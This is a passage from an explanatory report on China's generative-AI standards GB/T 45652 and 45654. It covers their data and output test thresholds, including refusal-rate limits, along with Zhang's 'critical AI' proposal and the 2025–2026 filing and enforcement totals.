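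The companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652, also requires each type of data to come from at least two sources, each supplying at least 1 per cent. Both standards forbid collecting data that the owner has clearly placed off limits, for instance through a website's instructions to crawlers. Both also require providers that use foreign data to combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, without giving a figure. This requirement makes the scarcity of Chinese text, which worries Zhang, a bigger problem.

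An appendix to GB/T 45654 describes further tests for reference only, but the 90 per cent mark for answers also appears in the main text. The table shows the tests for a text chatbot trained on 50 million documents, using the smallest permitted samples.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 documents | 96% acceptable | 160 |
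| Training data, checked by software | 5 million documents (10%) | 98% acceptable | 100,000 |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 15 refused |

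The chatbot could pass both data tests, give acceptable answers to 930 of the 1,000 questions in each answer test, and refuse 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse. It would still fail the assessment of its outputs if it refused 18, or 6 per cent, of the 300 questions it should answer. Those questions cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

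The 90 per cent mark applies to what the model produces before any other processing, so a filter added by the app does not count towards it. A company that has built a medical chatbot on another firm's model therefore depends largely on that firm for its result. A model that gives acceptable answers 91 per cent of the time would, by chance, fall below 90 per cent in about one in eight random samples of 1,000. A provider that assesses itself can also write its own test questions, as long as they cover the 31 listed risks.

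Most of those risks concern prohibited content, discrimination, commercial violations and harm to other people's rights. Ordinary factual error is not among them, though a seriously unscientific answer counts as a failure in services with high security needs, such as medicine. Under GB/T 45652, providers are to evaluate whether their data is true, but the standard sets no pass mark. As a result, the "truth" and "accuracy" that Article 7 kept from the draft remain largely unmeasured.

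### Which models Zhang would review more strictly

No comment by Zhang on Article 17 or on these thresholds has come to light. Her views on assessment come from her work on a future AI law. In her 2024 paper on AI legislation she called for regulation suited to China's circumstances and stage of development. In her essay of the same year she explained how the scholars' draft would do this: stricter duties for "critical AI" and lighter ones for everyone else. Critical AI has three parts:

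- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of capability.

Developers and providers of critical AI would also have duties covering internal organisation, risk assessment, disclosure of risks and emergency response. Zhang intends the arrangement to keep AI safe and leave room for innovation. She does not estimate what assessments cost developers, but she thinks that concentrating on critical AI would greatly reduce the burden on ordinary developers. Cheng reports that companies find that the assessment of large models partly duplicates the technology ethics review, and she wants simpler filing for small firms.

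Zhang's test would cover different systems from Article 17. A poetry app open to everyone may need an assessment today because it reaches the public, but it would hardly count as critical. A diagnostic model that a hospital uses internally falls outside the Measures, yet it could be critical because lives depend on it. A very capable foundation model could qualify because of its capability, whether or not it could sway public opinion. Zhang's test is better than Article 17 for identifying risks of physical harm and the dangers of powerful models, but less suited to the concerns of a regulator of online speech.

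In her essay, Zhang proposes exempting free, open-source AI, but does not explain whether the exemption would cover an open model capable enough to be critical, or whether a critical system would need official approval before launch. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who presents a rival expert draft in the same collection, would require a permit for developing or providing anything on a "negative list" of risky AI. Other services with enough users would only have to file, and regulators would supervise them afterwards.

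### Filings and enforcement in 2026

Generative AI services have a further filing procedure, which official totals count separately from algorithm filing. Applications that directly call an already filed model can register with a local regulator instead. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Well over half of each total was added in 2025.

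Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026. A later notice from Digital Policy Alert adds 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 filings and 530 registrations. On average, 30 services a month completed filing in those four months, compared with 37 a month in 2025. The review has not closed the market, but the totals do not show how many companies failed, gave up or never applied.

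Enforcement intensified in 2026 because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The February issue of the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) ("AI Monthly") lists a CAC crackdown on false information spread without AI labels, and five unfair-competition cases that the market regulator published. Missing labels are publicly visible, but checking a model's training data requires an inspection, for which Article 19 obliges providers to explain the data's source, scale and type.

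CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard relies on those companies to repeat the security assessment themselves after every important update.
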